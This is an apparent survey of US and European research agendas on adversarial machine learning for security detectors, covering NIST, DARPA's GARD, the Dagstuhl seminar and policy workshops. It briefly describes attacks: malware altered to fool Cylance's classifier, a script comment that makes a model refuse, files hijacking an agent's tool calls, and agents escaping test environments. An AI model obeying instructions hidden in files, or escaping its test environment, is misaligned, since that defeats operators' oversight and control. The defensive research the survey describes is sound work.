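In June 2019 NITRD, the programme that coordinates US federal computing research, gathered academics, company researchers and officials at the University of Maryland to identify gaps in research on AI and security, so that the government could plan its spending. Their detailed report appears in Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020).

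The participants complained that AI researchers had no common, precise definition of the attacker. Cryptographers state what an attacker knows and can do before they call a system secure, and the participants wanted the same for AI. They called for defences against both outsiders and attackers who know the model and every defence around it. But they warned that researchers who ignore the practical limits of an application may exaggerate the danger. The later experiments that let a network attacker change the defender's clock ignored such limits.

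The participants also wanted training methods to limit the influence of any small group of examples, and developers to record where their data came from. They suggested that defenders could limit queries or set up decoys to stop attackers from studying a model. They called on the government to pay for open testbeds and for datasets beyond image classification. They thought a lack of these was holding back research in fields including intrusion detection.

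Only one paragraph of the report deals directly with attacks on AI used for defence. It proposes checking a model's decisions against explicit rules, such as which computers may communicate, and building models that give evidence for their decisions. The participants set no order of priority. They thought a detailed plan would take many organisations many years.

At a National Academies workshop the same year, Wenke Lee said that researchers had to solve the problem of false positives in detectors (National Academies, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, 2019). He also said that security staff would not trust a model that could not explain its decisions, and that experts' knowledge of a field was important in choosing features. Like the federal participants, he wanted practical constraints to shape the study of attacks. For example, ordinary image compression can remove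 the tiny changes that fool an image classifier.

David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said there was no useful way to measure the robustness of a whole system. He asked for performance measures, more test data, closer contact between researchers and users, and quick trials with user feedback. He also proposed that machines make decisions when their confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm, as in spam filtering, and that people decide when confidence is low and a mistake would be serious.

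Using a detector's confidence to decide which files a person should review works for accidental errors but is risky against an attacker, who can make the detector confident and wrong. Skylight Cyber did this to Cylance's model, and a company using that rule would not have sent the altered malware to a person for review.

Researchers have since met some of these requests. EMBER2024, for example, includes a separate set of malware that antivirus products missed at first. But network researchers are still finding errors in their standard datasets, and participants in a 2022 workshop again asked the government for test beds.

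### Hoffman's advice to governments

Hoffman addressed his four recommendations to governments. The first was that developers should build security into detectors from the start. This would require a realistic threat model for each use, because an attacker who can repeatedly test files on a detector calls for different defences from one who can only guess at its design. It would also require guarantees that remain valid as a detector learns, because a certificate for one version may not apply to the next. He cited an expert who compared the field to cryptography in the 1920s, when even the best systems were easy to break and nobody had a proper way to measure security.

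Second, he recommended combining different kinds of detector and keeping safeguards that do not use machine learning. Several models trained on the same data may all learn the same false clue. He preferred designs such as Project Blackfin, in which the security company F-Secure set out to build several agents that each model a different aspect of a network.

The third was to find and protect the data and software that many defenders share, including VirusTotal and open-source tools. He advised against creating the dependency at all where a failure would do too much damage. The fourth was to stop rival states from stealing or sabotaging models during development. He cited a report that a Chinese military unit had been buying foreign antivirus products, probably to look for ways around them.

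Later research supports the second and third recommendations but also shows how hard they are to carry out. Ponte and colleagues found that layers add little if a fast path lets one model decide alone. Two research teams have shown how false labels can enter training data through VirusTotal, but the remedies one team recommended remain untested. The fourth recommendation has a gap, because protecting a vendor's offices and data does not help against someone who buys the product. In Hoffman's own example, Skylight's researchers needed only to buy it.

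### What the Dagstuhl seminar wanted to measure

In July 2022, 24 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Five of them worked for companies, including Google and Facebook. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, reports the conclusions of four working groups. The groups addressed most of their requests to other researchers.

One group asked why the field had so little influence on practice. It blamed researchers' habit of testing on a few old image collections, which it thought the incentives encouraged. Testing a company's system without permission can bring legal trouble, while getting permission can take months, and the company may change the system before the experiment ends. Papers about real flaws also attract few citations, because nobody can improve on an attack once the company has repaired the flaw. The group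 gave four examples, each with fewer than 60 citations. It recommended closer cooperation with companies but proposed no way to change the incentives.

Another group looked at malware detectors that have to keep learning. A detector updated only on new files tends to miss old ones it used to catch, while retraining on everything takes a lot of computation. Average accuracy can hide these losses. For example, a detector that catches 900 of 1,000 known malicious files might catch 930 after an update because it gained 80 and lost 50, and an attacker who kept those 50 could use them again. The group wanted researchers to compare each updated detector with one trained from scratch on all the data, and to give more weight to missed malware than to false alarms.

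A third group listed six properties that explanations of a model's decisions should have in security. One was that a large change in a detector's score should visibly change the explanation, so that an analyst could notice an attack. The group warned that attackers can already change some models' decisions without changing the explanation.

The last group wanted to measure the resources an attack takes. Most defences fail against an attacker with full access to the model and unlimited time, but a criminal has neither. The group settled on the average or median number of queries as the most useful general measure, since computing costs and human effort are hard to estimate. It added that the right statistic depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose that disguising ten malicious files takes 5, 40, 200, 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,200, 2,000 and 5,000 queries. The median is 600, but an attacker who needs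 only one of the files, no matter which, could make five queries on each and succeed within 50.

In the 2021 phishing contest, query counts were a poor guide to how long the contestants took. This is a reason for caution in using them, though they are still useful for comparing defences.

The group also asked whether any defence that fails against an attacker who has the model is still hard for everyone else to beat. The secret key in Gmail's file-type model is a partial answer, though Google's researchers measured the attacker's effort in changed bytes rather than queries. The group's own suggestion was to add random noise to a model's answers, but test results have been less encouraging. When Ennaji and colleagues added noise to the features of suspicious network traffic, their detector caught fewer attacks than before.

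Apruzzese, Anderson and Pierazzi attended the seminar. Their study of real attackers, published later that year, followed the seminar's call for cooperation with companies by examining a working phishing detector.

### Treating AI flaws like other software flaws

Also in July 2022, CSET and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop where security staff, AI researchers, lawyers and officials discussed whether companies could handle flaws in AI through the existing system for software flaws. In that system, a researcher reports a flaw, the vendor repairs it and a public database lists it under a number. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the workshop and lists four differences between AI flaws and software flaws. The cases already described illustrate most of these differences.

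| How AI flaws differ | Example |
|---|---|
| They arise from training data and are hard to predict | Cylance's model had apparently learned to trust text from a game |
| A repair may require retraining and may reduce accuracy | Adversarial training cut the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97% |
| They may affect only one version of a model | Proofpoint's newer engine adjusted its scores for each recipient |
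| People disagree about what counts as a flaw | Skylight's researchers did not consider the Cylance problem a software vulnerability |

Companies may keep running an AI system with a known flaw and try to limit the damage. Musser and colleagues still thought the existing approach to handling security flaws could be extended to AI, and most participants endorsed 11 recommendations. Under these, companies would manage security risks throughout an AI system's life and share information about attacks. Cybersecurity regulators would explain how their rules apply to AI. Governments would fund open-source security tools and, as well as writing standards, provide test beds or enable others to audit models.

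Most of the recommendations concern organisations and habits, because Musser and colleagues thought the problem might be as much social as technical. The participants also saw no need to change anti-hacking laws to cover attacks on AI. That leaves the legal risk the Dagstuhl group described, which is that existing laws against attacking models may also deter researchers from testing them.

The existing system had already handled the Cylance and Proofpoint flaws before the workshop, but each was in a single vendor's product. The system is less suited to weaknesses that affect a whole type of model, since no single vendor can repair them.

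### DARPA's GARD programme

The US military's research agency, DARPA, was already paying for work on robust models. DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme that February. The agency said existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance, and it wanted new ones with broader protection. Its example of an attack was an altered stop sign that a self-driving car mistakes for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

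The U.S. Department of Defense's *GARD* (2022) also describes a theoretical aim, which was to work out where machine-learning systems are vulnerable and which properties make them more robust. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA expected to fund several teams in one technical area and a single team in the other.

The clearest results are tools for testing. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a testbed in which researchers can repeatedly run known attacks against a defence under different conditions. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attempts to infer private information. Other researchers had started the library, and GARD paid to develop it further. ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that the programme also used a public collection of images for testing attacks with printed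 patches, and that the programme's manager wanted to teach researchers to avoid common mistakes in evaluating their defences.

Hoffman describes a 2020 study in which one group of researchers defeated 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. Their inventors had tested each one against repeated attacks, but the tests were too weak.

The evidence about GARD's defences is thinner. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against patches and noise patterns, and had given some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. According to budget documents, the programme would wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. In ClearanceJobs (2024), Turek said DARPA had developed some of the new algorithms with researchers at Google and released open-source tools to improve defences generally. Turek was judging his own agency's programme,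 and state-of-the-art defences can still be easy to fool.

Security companies can use the toolbox on their own detectors. But GARD's work on patches offers little direct help with malware, because a printed patch on a photographed object has little in common with a program that must still run after an attacker changes it.

### NIST's new taxonomy

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of its next guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes countermeasures and defines the field's terms, so that later standards can use a common vocabulary. The five contributors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute.

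Four attacks described earlier show how most of these headings work.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | In use | Get malware accepted | Add content to a file | The whole model |
| Proofpoint copy | In use | Build a copy | Send email and read the scores | Scores only |
| Blocking a rival's bid | Training | Hide one message | Send spam that the filter learns from | Some words of the message |
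| GuardBreaker | In use | Make a model refuse to answer | Put a comment in a script | Not known |

The first two attacks happen at the same stage but need different repairs. Cylance had to change its model, while Proofpoint's customers only had to stop the scores from leaking. Shared headings help people notice such differences, but they can't be used to determine which attack is more common or which repair to fund first.

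The draft replaces the AI 100-2 series. NIST (2025) described the previous edition, published that March, in almost the same words, so the main headings have not changed. The most visible difference is that NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", and its general topic page is titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Despite the name, the draft still covers attacks on machine learning in general.

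The change of focus matters more. NIST (2026) says in a bulletin that the new draft concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model uses tools and takes actions by itself, and has a new index of attacks on them. According to OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), NIST's 2025 edition divided systems into predictive AI, which includes ordinary detectors, and generative AI, such as chatbots. NIST had already rewritten the section on generative AI for that edition.

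This should help companies that let a language model examine malware and run commands. ESET has warned that, in such systems, a malicious file might take over some of the model's tool calls. A company that uses decision trees to scan attachments will probably find less that is new.

### Incident reports and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also working on how organisations should respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction. Future work may include updating NIST's general guidance on security incidents and improving how organisations share information. Musser and colleagues called for such sharing more than three years ago, but this part of their agenda is still mostly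 at the planning stage.

The agencies have moved faster on agents that misbehave. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including notifying the government and informing the public. But the agencies define a control incident as one in which no operator or attacker told the agent to act as it did. This definition excludes cases where an attacker evades a malware detector or a language model obeys an instruction hidden in a file.

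NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* comes closer to the subject of detectors. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and one of its three parts concerns organisations that use AI for defence. The others cover protecting AI systems and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 to show the direction of the work and ask readers whether its structure and topics were useful. It held a workshop on the draft on 14 January 2026.

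Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that she thought the draft was good guidance for people without much expertise in AI security, but that it did not cover systems in which one AI directs another. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026.

This kind of profile helps an organisation check that it has considered a risk, but it can't settle a research question, such as how much ordinary malware a company should be willing to miss in return for robustness. NIST's (2026) agenda for the January workshop also listed separate projects on adversarial machine learning and on security controls for AI systems. A company that wants advice about its detectors may have to combine several of these documents.

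### The proposals compared

A dash in the table means that the subject is not among the requests or projects described above.

| Proposal | Threat models | Test data | Adaptive attackers | Incident reporting | System design | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal workshop, 2019 | Precise definitions, as in cryptography | Open testbeds, beyond images | Attackers who know every defence | — | Checks on a model's decisions | Federal research money |
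| National Academies workshop, 2019 | Attacks that are possible in practice | More data and better measures | — | — | People decide when stakes are high and confidence is low | — |
| Hoffman, 2021 | One for each security use | — | Guarantees that survive updates | — | Varied models and other safeguards | Government support |
| Dagstuhl seminar, 2022 | Outsiders with limited queries | Real systems instead of old benchmarks | Count the queries an attack needs | — | — | — |
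| Musser and colleagues, 2023 | — | Test beds and audits | — | Companies share information | Risk management throughout a system's life | Public money for open-source tools |
| GARD, from 2019 | Many attacks instead of a fixed list | Armory and a set of patch images | Better evaluation of defences | — | — | DARPA paid for research |
| NIST, 2025–2026 | Taxonomy of attacks | — | — | Planned update of guidance | Cyber AI Profile | — |

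The agreement on threat models and test data is convincing because it includes people with different interests. Incident reporting came late, which is unfortunate for research on detectors, since the strongest objection to that research is that nobody knows how often criminals carry out such attacks.

### Where the agendas for detectors are thin

Of these proposals, only Hoffman's is mainly about detectors. The National Academies speakers and one Dagstuhl group discussed detectors directly, while the others dealt with AI in general and mentioned detectors as one use. Pierazzi and colleagues found the same imbalance in research when they counted papers on malware.

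General work on precise threat models and better tests is useful for any model. But detectors have some problems that a self-driving car or a chatbot does not, and false alarms are the most important. Lee raised the subject in 2019, yet none of the later requests in the table includes reporting robustness at a fixed, low false positive rate. Without that requirement, a defence can look successful because it flags more of everything.

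The Dagstuhl group's advice to give more weight to missed malware could make this worse if researchers applied it carelessly. The group was right about the harm a single missed file can do, but Lee's point about the number of alarms also holds. Suppose missing a malicious file does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the imaginary company with a million files a day, 1,000 of them malicious, catching another 1% of the malware would stop ten more files, which would prevent as much harm as 1,000 false alarms cause. The change is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the false positive rate by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

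Incident reports would also need to contain different information. A report about an agent that escapes its test environment can describe what the agent did, but a report about malware that gets past a detector would need to include the score the detector gave it, whether another layer of defence caught it, and whether someone had altered the file to lower that score. Vendors hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it, even when there is a general request to share information.

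It is also unclear who should test whole products. Google's researchers argued for attacking complete systems, and Musser and colleagues wanted governments to make audits possible. But vendors keep the design of commercial antivirus software secret, partly for good reason, and none of these agendas explains who would have the right to test it or who would see the results.

### Disagreements about what should come first

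One disagreement is over whether to prove that a system is safe or monitor it for failures. The federal workshop called for methods for formally verifying AI, and Hoffman asked for guarantees that survive retraining. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supported having organisations continuously monitor and update AI systems instead. The proof extends the logician Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

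Defenders can combine formal proofs with monitoring. Designers can prove that adding content never lowers a monotone classifier's maliciousness score, and general limits on what can be proved about AI do not invalidate that proof. The classifier still needs monitoring because attackers can remove content and ordinary software changes over time. A proof is worth the effort where attackers favour one kind of change that designers can describe exactly, but monitoring has to come first in all other cases.

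Researchers also disagree about which attacker to plan for. The federal participants wanted defences against attackers who know everything about a system. The Dagstuhl group on costs thought outsiders with a limited budget mattered more in practice. Its view suits a filter on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor can limit queries. It suits antivirus software on customers' computers much less well, because an attacker can buy a copy and test it without limit.

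The hardest conflict is over openness. The federal workshop and GARD favoured public tools, and Musser and colleagues wanted companies to share what they knew about attacks, but Hoffman wanted to keep rivals away from training data and the inner workings of models. The federal participants also recognised the problem and asked whether some security data was more useful to attackers than to defenders, and whether anyone should collect it.

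Part of the answer is to publish methods but withhold the details that would help attackers. Google published the design of Gmail's defence but kept the key secret. Vendors could likewise publish how they test a detector and how often it fails, while withholding the model and the files that evaded it. Sharing those files is harder to arrange. Other defenders could train on them, but an attacker who obtained them would have a collection of files already known to evade detection.
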